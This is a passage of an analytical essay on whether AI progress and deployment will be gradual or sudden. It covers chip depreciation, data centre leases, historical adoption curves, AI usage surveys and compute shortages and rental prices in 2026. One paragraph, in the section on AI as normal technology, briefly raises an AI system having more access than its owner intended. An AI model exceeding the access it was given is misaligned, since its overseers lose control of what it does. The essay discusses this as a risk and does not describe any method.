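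Kshirsagar also argues that older chips become obsolete. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, runs models four to five times as fast as the H100. But a chip that does a fifth of the work can still be worth running. In April 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) expected B200 rents to settle above $5 an hour. At a fifth of that rate, an H100 would earn more than $1 an hour, while Zeoli puts the cash cost of keeping it running at about $0.40. By Whelan's retirement rule, the owner should keep the older chip.

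Cloud companies have kept old chips for a long time. Google closed its last P100 service in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by Zeoli's count. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* gives seven to nine years for several older chips on Microsoft's cloud, including about seven and a half for the V100. These figures count from each chip's launch, so a machine bought two years after launch was two years younger when it retired. Cao and colleagues put the typical deployment in a data centre at about three years, roughly the length of the warranty, but their own cluster shows that a chip can keep working after it leaves its first owner.

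AI chips' resale prices fall much faster than their working capacity. A V100 that cost $10,000 at launch sold for $60 in March 2026, and an A100 that cost $12,000 sold for $1,900. Cao and colleagues found that both chips lost value at an increasing rate as they aged. Whelan's model predicts this pattern for machines that lose value because their owners expect to retire them, and Whelan found it in mainframe data.

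A chip can also remain useful after it stops being used to train frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. For the five designs it could assess from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. So a chip may help train frontier models for about four years, then run finished models for several more. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also argues that moving older chips to less demanding work extends their economic life.

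For investors, the gap between three years and eight is enormous. For takeoff, it depends on how fast the stock of chips is growing. The share formula from the vintage-capital models gives the time until half the stock is new, if a three-year life means that a third of chips leave each year and an eight-year life means that an eighth do:

| Growth of the chip stock | Three-year life | Eight-year life |
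|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 5.8 months | 6.8 months |
| Grows 50% a year | 11 months | 16 months |
| No growth | 2.1 years | 5.5 years |

During a boom, both sides of the accounting dispute should expect roughly the same rate of renewal. Their disagreement starts to matter if the boom ends.

### Data centres

Data centre buildings change more slowly than the chips inside them. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool it. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that a rack of modern AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and needs liquid cooling or something similar. Many existing data centres are therefore poorly suited to the newest chips, and converting them can be expensive. At a new 200-megawatt training campus, the building and its power supply account for about a third of the $8.2 billion cost, and computing equipment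 for the rest.

The financing of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre shows that investors expect such a building to last about twenty years. Meta has agreed to five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, and the project's debt matures when the last one ends. Meta could replace the chips several times in that period. It can leave at each renewal, but it must then make up the difference if the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. This arrangement suggests that neither Meta nor its lenders are sure the building will still suit the chips of the 2040s.

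A better algorithm that runs on the installed chips requires no changes to the building. But if an algorithm works well only on the densest new systems, an old site may need new wiring and cooling to run it, even when its owner can get the chips.

### Why scarcity keeps old chips running

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. According to Zeoli, H100s rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. Then demand exceeded supply, and the contract price rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

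The shortage has continued. *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after their launch. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to the Chinese-language report *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in persuading buyers that its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" gives only the highest increase, but the contracts and price surveys also suggest that older chips are holding their value.

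Tunguz took the growing gap between rents for the B200 and the H200, an improved H100, as a warning for owners of old chips. By April 2026 the gap was back to $1.80 an hour, close to its level when the B200 launched. A wider gap shows that buyers will pay extra for the newer design, but the older one isn't necessarily losing value, since both rents can rise while the gap widens.

Whelan's retirement rule explains how high rents keep chips in use. If rents fall at a steady rate, it gives:

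years of use left = ln(rent ÷ running cost) ÷ yearly rate of decline

Zeoli reports that an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, and that rents have fallen by an average of 18% a year since 2020. At that rate, a rent of $1.30 would fall to the running cost in about six years, when the chip would be retired. If a shortage permanently doubled the rent, the chip would last more than nine years. If rents doubled for only two years and then returned to their old path, it would still retire in six. Only chips that would have retired during those two years would stay in use longer, and their owners would have a reason to switch them all off at about the same time when the shortage ended.

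Better software gets more tokens out of each chip, but this may not relieve the shortage. While Hopper rents were rising, the price of tokens fell by almost 60% between May and November 2026, according to Kress, who said customers responded by using so many more tokens that demand for chips went up. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for models with publicly available weights similarly extends the life of older GPUs. It calculates that the cheapest suitable model of this kind completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn sells data on GPU prices, so it isn't a disinterested party either.

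A shortage of electricity can shorten the time old chips stay in use, while a shortage of new chips tends to lengthen it. If a site has a fixed power supply and room for modern racks, every old chip uses electricity that a new one would use more efficiently. On the large model in Cao and colleagues' tests, H100s produced about thirty times as many tokens per kilowatt-hour as V100s. An owner who keeps running V100s gives up those extra tokens, and so may scrap the chips early. But if the building can't power or cool modern racks, the old chips aren't using electricity that new ones could use there. Scarcity therefore extends chips' lives most reliably when new chips are hard to get or the old building can't take them.

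### Trained models

A model's weights reflect the methods and data used when its developer trained it. If someone later finds a better training method, the developer has to start a new run, or at least train the existing model further, to benefit from it. In this respect a trained model is more fixed than a chip.

A better method of running models, by contrast, often works with existing weights. Cao and colleagues' software, for example, ran the Llama models as they were. But some ways of shrinking a model or speeding it up make its answers worse unless the developer retrains it.

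Once a developer has trained new weights, it can copy them to every chip that can hold them, which a factory can't do with new machines. If a new training method makes a model three times as useful and the run takes four months, users see no change for four months, and then the whole service can triple in usefulness within days. A chip that is three times as good also takes time to arrive, but it then raises the average performance of the chips in use gradually, as owners buy more of it. Advances in both weights and chips are therefore delayed, but those in chips are spread out much more. A developer can still choose to release a new model gradually, and customers may stay with the old version for a while.

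Models can become obsolete quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, though releases so close together may share much of their training. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that the value of one company's model falls whenever a competitor's model improves, even though its weights haven't changed. Like Whelan's lightbulb, the old model loses value without losing capacity. But an old model is easier to scrap than an old computer, because the chips that ran it can run its replacement.

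### Workplaces

Whelan's support costs covered technicians, software, staff training and the cost of reorganising a business around its computers. Kshirsagar lists similar commitments among companies that use AI. Engineers spend months connecting a provider's models to a company's systems, and the company then builds its security certifications, operating procedures and staff training around that provider.

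These commitments don't stop every improvement. Kshirsagar points out that customers tied to a provider get its upgrades automatically. If a company already uses AI to answer customers' emails, a better model can improve the answers on the day the provider installs it.

The division of work between people and AI is harder to change. Suppose an AI system takes five minutes to draft a report and an employee then takes ten to check it. If a new model drafts the report in one minute, the total falls from fifteen minutes to eleven, so drafting five times faster raises output by only 36%. The new model may also be accurate enough to make most of the checking unnecessary, but the company can reduce the checking only after it has tested the model, changed its rules and decided who is responsible for mistakes. Until then, each report needs ten minutes of an employee's time, much as each machine in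 a putty-clay factory needs its operator.

The putty-clay assumption therefore fits the workplace better than the chip, although people can rewrite a procedure without waiting for it to wear out. The table shows how far the assumption holds at each layer.

| Layer | What is fixed | Typical replacement time | Does an algorithmic advance reach it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Memory, bandwidth, links between chips, number formats | About 4 years at the frontier; often 7–9 years from a design's launch until large clouds retire it | Usually, if the program suits the hardware; otherwise with a much smaller gain |
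| Data centres | Power supply, cooling, power per rack | Probably decades for the site (20 years of leases at Hyperion), with several generations of chips inside | Yes, if it runs on the installed chips; no, if it needs denser racks |
| Trained models | Weights, which embody the training methods of their date | Often months between releases at a leading developer | Often, for a better way of running models; a better training method needs a new run |
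| Workplaces | Procedures, skills, certifications, links to a provider's systems | Months for the technical links; often longer for the organisation of work | Yes, for tasks AI already does; no, if people must reorganise their work |

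## What past adoption curves show

People have often taken decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. This slow adoption is the main evidence that AI's effects will be gradual even if AI itself improves in leaps. The historical record is easy to misread, because adoption curves with the same shape can have different causes.

### The logistic curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

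**share of use at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))**

K is the ceiling, the share that use eventually reaches, b is the rate, and m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. The start also depends on m, since use passes a tenth of the ceiling 2.2 ÷ b years earlier. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 ÷ b years, and economists often compare technologies by this "10–90 time".

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted the S-shaped adoption curve to American farmers' use of hybrid seed, describing each district by when adoption began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) then explained all three largely by profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. They made up a tenth of the corn planted in parts of Iowa by 1936, but reached that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia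 only after 1948. The South started later partly because breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the biggest markets. Once seed was on sale, farmers around Iowa switched fastest, because the same percentage gain was worth more on their larger harvests. Adoption levelled off close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but at only 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where hybrid seed paid only on better or irrigated land.

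The curve is better for describing a finished transition than for forecasting one. While use is far below the ceiling, it grows at a rate of almost exactly b, whatever the ceiling is. Suppose a technology does 1% of some kind of work and b is 1. After a year its share will be 2.3% if the ceiling is 10%, and 2.7% if the ceiling is 80%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a survey. The difference becomes obvious only after three years, when the shares are 7% and 16%. This assumes a fixed ceiling, but Griliches expected better hybrids to raise it.

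### Locomotives, factories and tractors

Companies can adopt the same machine at very different speeds, as American railways did with diesel locomotives. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, measured how long thirty of these railways took to go from 10% to 90% diesel. The average was nine years, and the median was between eight and ten. Six railways took three or four years, while three took fourteen or more.

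Those figures leave out the time before each railway started using diesels. The last major railway started about fifteen years after the first. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites Jeremy Greenwood's estimate that the 10–90 time for the whole industry was 25 years. A single company can therefore change much faster than its industry.

Factories took longer still to adopt electric motors. The first motors were probably installed in factories in 1883, but in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that the share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

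For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 that rate rose to more than 5%, and growth sped up in thirteen of fourteen industry groups. Over half of factory power was already electric when this surge began. The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in 1990 by comparing the dynamo with the computer, which was also in wide use by then but did not seem to be raising measured productivity. Motors spread over more than forty years, but much of their effect on output came in a single decade, and this sequence matters as much for takeoff as the delay does.

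American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors replaced most of them, and cars replaced some. A mid-sized tractor's price was about as low in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought far more of them after 1940. Many economists took this as a sign that farmers in the 1920s had been too slow to adopt tractors.

Delays look longer in cross-country studies because they are measured from a technology's invention. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. A later World Intellectual Property Organization paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, found an average of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. These averages combine steamships with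 the internet, and rich countries with poor ones, so they are a bad guide to any one new technology. The lags have also shrunk considerably. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached developed and developing countries within very few years of each other.

When a technology arrives and how much people then use it can follow different trends. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports that the gap between rich and poor countries in adoption dates has narrowed over 200 years, while the gap in intensity of use has widened. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that technologies do not spread along a logistic S-curve when measured by intensity of use. The S-curve is most reliable for counting who has a technology, which is often less interesting than how much they use it.

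### Why adoption takes so long

At least four things can delay the adoption of a useful technology. Potential users may have old equipment that still works. They may need time to find out whether the new technology is any good and how to use it. It may be too expensive or too crude at first, or wages may be too low for a labour-saving machine to pay for itself. And it may be worth little until people reorganise their work around it.

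If new technology is embodied in equipment, adoption can be slow because old equipment has to be replaced. Hybrid corn is a good test of this explanation because farmers plant new seed every year, so they could have switched in one season if replacement were the only obstacle. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from Griliches' estimates that the 10–90 time was between 4 and 12 years. Farmers doubted that the new seed was better, and almost none of them planted all their corn with it the first time they tried it. Seed supply was rarely the limit after the first few years. The remaining explanation is that farmers needed time to learn whether the seed was better, and they learned faster where the profits were large enough to be obvious.

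The railways' behaviour also fits an explanation based on learning, though less well. Railways that started late converted faster, presumably because they could see how diesels had worked for others. Mansfield could explain about 70% of the variation in conversion speed between railways by profitability, starting date, size and available cash. The age of a railway's steam locomotives did not significantly affect how quickly it bought diesels, but it did affect how quickly it put them to use.

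Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993), in *Competitive Diffusion*, point out that railways were still buying *new* steam locomotives long after diesels came into use. Reluctance to scrap working engines can't explain those purchases, so it can't fully explain the slow switch to diesel. Jovanovic and MacDonald conclude that information about the new technology was costly to get. But new steam engines may also have been the better buy for a while. Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that diesels spread when they did because they got better and because wartime wages rose, which made the larger crews that steam engines needed more expensive.

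Manuelli and Seshadri's study of tractors makes this case in detail. In their model, farmers rent whatever mix of tractors, horses, land and labour is cheapest each year, with no learning, borrowing limits or switching costs. Given actual prices, wages and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model produces an S-curve close to the real one. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became uneconomical only when wages rose. The model has about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and falls much further short if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

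So farmers in the 1920s were probably not foolish to keep their horses. However, two of Manuelli and Seshadri's choices help their model fit the evidence. They adjusted overall farm productivity so that total output matched the data. They also averaged prices over five years, which they admit partly stands in for the adjustment costs they left out.

Electrification is the clearest case of reorganisation. A steam-powered factory had one engine turning long shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Next they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine, which let them remove the shafts, build lighter single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the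 work. David and Wright found that this last step brought savings well beyond the fuel bill, because materials moved faster and one section could stop without halting the rest.

Old equipment slowed adoption here as well. Existing factories worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay until the 1920s, when power was cheap, investment was booming and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. It is hard to say how long reorganisation alone would have taken.

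### When the curve is S-shaped, and when it is a step

Jovanovic and Yatsenko combine two of these causes in a model of a firm that uses old and new equipment side by side. In the model, people gradually learn to get more out of each new type, and old and new equipment are complements, so each is worth more when the firm has some of the other. Their main result is that the model produces an S-curve only if both features are present.

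Removing either learning or complementarity eliminates the S-curve. Without learning, new equipment has its greatest advantage over its rivals on the day it appears, so firms buy heavily at once and there is no slow start. Without complementarity, old and new equipment are perfect substitutes, so firms have no reason to mix them. They wait until learning has gone far enough, then put all their investment into the new type. A steady fall in price alone doesn't produce an S-curve either. Firms buy first for the tasks where the gain is largest and then add less and less, so the curve is steepest at the start.

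The length of the wait under perfect substitution is easy to derive. Let γ be the rate at which each new generation of equipment improves on the last, and φ the rate at which people learn to use a given generation. Equipment based on a design that is s years old has fallen behind the newest by a factor of e^(−γs), but people have learned to get a fraction 1 − e^(−φs) of its potential. The firm picks the age at which the product of the two is highest:

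**delay = (1 ÷ φ) × ln(1 + φ ÷ γ)**

Jovanovic and Yatsenko use φ = 0.6, which means that people learn 95% of what there is to learn in five years, and γ = 0.0075, which means that designs improve by 0.75% a year. With these values, the delay is 7.3 years. Firms lose little by waiting when designs improve this slowly, so they wait until they can get about 99% of the equipment's potential.

If each year's design were twice as good as the last and people learned no faster, the delay would fall to about one year, and firms would adopt when they could get only 46% of the potential. Faster improvement would shorten adoption lags and leave more capability unused. This extrapolates far outside the range the model was built for, but it fits a common experience with AI, where people move to a new AI model before they have worked out what the old one could do.

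In the model, the more easily a new technology can replace the old one, the more its adoption looks like a step. An AI system that helps an accountant with one part of the job spreads through a firm bit by bit, while one that can take over the whole job, with the same inputs and outputs, might have almost no effect for a while and then spread very suddenly.

It may seem odd that Manuelli and Seshadri got an S-curve with neither learning nor complementarity of this kind. The difference is that Jovanovic and Yatsenko assume technology improves at a constant rate in a steadily growing economy, whereas real wages and tractor quality moved unevenly. So an S-curve by itself is poor evidence about what caused it. To separate the causes, one needs data on individual firms:

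| Cause of delay | What it predicts | A test for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment still works | Firms due for a replacement switch first | Do companies whose old software contracts have just ended adopt sooner than similar companies with years to run? |
| Learning | Late starters catch up quickly, even at unchanged prices | With the same model at the same price, do later adopters reach heavy use in fewer months? |
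| Price, quality and wages | Use follows relative costs, down as well as up | Does use jump within weeks of a price cut or a better model, before procedures change? |
| Reorganisation | Firms with the same equipment get very different results | Do companies founded around AI do a far larger share of their work with it than older rivals? |

The last test has a precedent in research by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, which the BBC article describes. They found around 2000 that some companies had gained a lot from computers and others little or nothing, depending on whether they had reorganised.

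### How much AI people use

Whether AI has spread quickly depends on what one counts. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a survey of working-age Americans by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that nearly 40% used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in late 2024. Only 9% of workers used it every workday, and it assisted between 1 and 5% of all working hours. Generative AI therefore seems to be in the steep middle of its adoption curve if one counts users, but near the start if one counts working hours.

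All three measures have risen since. In the same economists' August 2025 survey, about 55% of working-age adults used generative AI, and workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using it, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. Gallup found that in the last three months of 2025, about 12% of American employees used AI at work every day, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and roughly half never used it.

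Putting the two figures for working hours into the logistic formula, with a ceiling of 100%, gives b = 0.46 and a 10–90 time of about nine and a half years. That is close to the time the average railway took to convert to diesel, and much shorter than the 25 years the whole industry took. On this curve, AI use would reach half of all working hours in about 2031. The estimate rests on only two surveys, and the true ceiling is unknown. It also treats AI as one fixed technology, but a tool that drafts emails and an agent that runs a project for a day probably follow different adoption curves.

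Hours spent using AI are also becoming a worse measure of the work AI does. A survey counts an hour when an employee works with a chatbot for an hour, but only two minutes when the employee spends two minutes giving an agent a task that takes it all night. The share of hours spent using AI could even fall while the share of work that AI does rises. Measuring deployment properly would mean tracking finished tasks, which few surveys do.

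Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that national accounts mismeasure AI, partly because companies rent it through cloud services, which the accounts often treat as a running cost instead of an investment. The fall in their trial price index for AI services, taken alone, would point to very wide use in the years ahead. But their estimates of how companies respond to prices suggest more limited use. Those estimates are consistent with companies having invested too little in the procedures and skills that make AI useful, and with the tasks AI can't do holding back the rest.

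### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue from this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of these from adoption. Methods can improve quickly, but products take longer because developers have to make them reliable in real-world conditions. Adoption can move only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slower still in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

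Narayanan and Kapoor also objected early to headline adoption figures. Bick, Blandin and Deming had found that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that PCs were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing to try, so the comparison should account for how much people use each one. They thought AI might even have spread more slowly by that measure.

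One reply is that software can be delivered much faster than machines. A railway had to order each diesel locomotive and wait for a factory to build it, but an AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day, although a chip shortage may limit how much they can use it. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than locomotives did. It is a weaker reply to the example of electricity, because manufacturers that already had electric motors still took years to rearrange their factories. The reply is strongest for tasks that a company already uses AI to do.

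Unlike tractors, AI agents may also do part of their own integration. They can write the code that connects them to a company's records, read its manuals and test their own output. Bontadini and colleagues make a related point about management, that coordinating work is itself a task and AI is starting to do parts of it. How much this helps depends on what else causes the delay. Suppose a company needs six months of engineering to install an AI system and another six for approvals, trials and retraining. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to 6.6. It can't fall below six months however fast the engineering gets, because the other steps still take that long.

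A new company can avoid much of the second six months because it has no old procedures to change. If its costs are low enough, it can take older companies' customers instead of persuading those companies to adopt AI. This competition could make adoption in an industry much faster than adoption within a typical firm, the reverse of what happened with diesels. Adoption would be slowest where newcomers need licences, expensive buildings or a long record of trust, and those are mostly the areas where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is already strongest.

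The most serious objection is that adoption curves describe how a technology spreads after someone has made it. They don't limit what a frontier laboratory can build or how it uses the result internally. In Bontadini and colleagues' model, AI producers speed up their own progress by using AI to make better AI, while the companies that buy it lag behind because they have to reorganise first. A laboratory also has unusually few obstacles to adopting its own models, because its staff know the technology, it needs no sales contract, and much of its work is already software.

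Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is not the same as power. A system can affect the world only through the access people give it, and they think people can limit that access. This argument holds for effects that require thousands of organisations to change, such as automating most office work. It is much less reassuring about harms that require only one user, or one system with more access than its owner intended. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't need the average company to have adopted it. Slow adoption could make that case worse, because the companies defending against the attack may still be testing AI.

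## When scarce compute smooths progress

A laboratory that uses its own AI doesn't have to wait for slow customers, but it still needs chips. A shortage of compute could therefore hold back the frontier as well as deployment. Slower progress isn't necessarily smoother, however. The argument that scarce compute smooths a takeoff has four premises:

1. The strongest AI systems need a large share of the available compute.
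2. The supply of compute grows gradually.
3. When compute is short, it goes to the most valuable uses first and reaches the others as supply grows.
4. The compute needed for a given capability doesn't fall suddenly.

If all four are true, nobody can build a far more powerful AI, or deploy it widely, until the hardware for it arrives, and outsiders can see the hardware coming. By contrast, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the Web spread quickly because many people already had computers and modems.

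The fourth premise fails if someone finds a much more efficient algorithm. Cutting compute needs tenfold would equal almost two and a half years of growth in the world's AI compute at the 2026 rate. The events of 2026 are a better test of the other three premises than of this one.

### How much compute the leaders use

OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generators and other uses.

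In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume for one calculation that training uses a tenth of a laboratory's research compute and experiments use the rest. If so, OpenAI's training took at most about 1.5% of the world's AI compute.

So the first premise is false if "available" means all the compute in the world, and closer to true if it means the chips that one company owns or rents. The difference matters because a leading laboratory can increase its compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI, two leaders together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

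After that, the leaders can grow only about as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. World supply is a weak limit on the frontier now, but it could become a strong one within a few years.

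### How quickly supply can grow

Several industries supply AI compute. A chip plant makes the processor, other companies make its fast memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. The finished chip then needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. The step with the least capacity limits output. If there are enough processors for 100 chips, enough memory for 120 and enough packaging for 80, the industry makes 80. Doubling the packaging raises output only to 100, because processors then run short. Even a large expansion at one step may therefore raise total output only a little.

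Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
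| A new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. This slows investment because few investors will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold one, wait to see whether the resulting AI makes money, and then decide on the next. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth about $15 billion, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but only around 2035 with longer lead times.

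Builders can sometimes beat these estimates. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The electricity supply is harder to speed up. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that securing grid capacity, transmission and permits can take several years. Power infrastructure makes up only about 5% of the cost of a large training campus, but the campus can't operate without it.

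Local politics can add to the wait. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on them in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. These votes slow the supply of compute but don't necessarily smooth it, because a developer that loses a site may have to start again in another queue for electricity.

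Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown fairly steadily so far. Wachter and Wachter put the total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026 (*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, 2026). In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, less than 1% more (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

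Growth in chip sales has been less even over the longer run. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Shipments from a single supplier can also jump. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

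Surges like Broadcom's have little effect on the world's stock of chips. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, one quarter's sales make up about a fifth of everything sold to date. If the whole industry unexpectedly sold twice as much as planned in one quarter, the stock would be a fifth larger than expected. That equals about two and a half months of usual growth, whereas an algorithmic leap is worth more than a year of progress. The second premise therefore holds well for the world as a whole, but much less well for a single laboratory or site.

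### Prices and rationing in 2026

Suppose a laboratory releases an AI agent that customers would happily run on ten million chips if they paid only what it costs to run, but the laboratory has one million. Prices rise until only the most valuable tenth of uses is left, and the others follow as supply grows. The time until everyone can use the agent is:

**years of shortage = ln(chips wanted ÷ chips available) ÷ yearly growth rate of supply**

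Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year. The frontier moved in a day, but at that rate the tenfold compute shortage holding back deployment lasts ln 10 ÷ ln 3.4, or 1.9 years. If better software also cut the compute needed to run the agent to a third each year, the shortage would last about one year.

The formula assumes constant demand. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, in which case the gap would widen almost threefold every year instead of closing. Longer inputs also reduce how many tokens the same chips can generate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for a large open model if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as in some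 long agent tasks. A shift from chatbots to agents can therefore cause a shortage even if the number of users stays the same.

The shortage that kept old chips in use in 2026 also led to rationing. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March 2026. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and Amazon said that limited capacity was holding back its growth. By April, rents for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled, according to FutureParty.

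The hourly rent of an H100 kept rising, from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*).

Anthropic's accounts show how much a leading laboratory would pay to avoid waiting for compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose to $17 billion but that it returned to an operating loss. Compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) explains that $5 billion went on short-term compute, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The $5 billion was about half of the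 quarter's compute bill. A $2 billion charge for matching donations also contributed to the loss.

The chip rental market eased in late November. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, cut rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026) reports this cut and also reports that market rents for three newer Nvidia chips were 9 to 24% below their autumn peaks. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also giving up about 50,000 rented H200s.

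Compute was still scarce. An H200 rented for $6.53 an hour, up from $4.56 in early September. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk said that groups of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has a financial interest because he is selling this compute, but the difference is plausible because many smaller jobs can run on scattered chips, while the largest training runs usually need chips with fast connections.

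The third premise therefore describes 2026 fairly well, with two qualifications. Laboratories rationed compute through usage limits as well as prices, and the "most valuable" use in a market is the one whose buyer will pay most, which may be the laboratory's own research.

### A forecast based on compute

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on the idea that compute limits progress. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over that period.

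Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. In the first equation, capability depends on effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. λ determines how much additional experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

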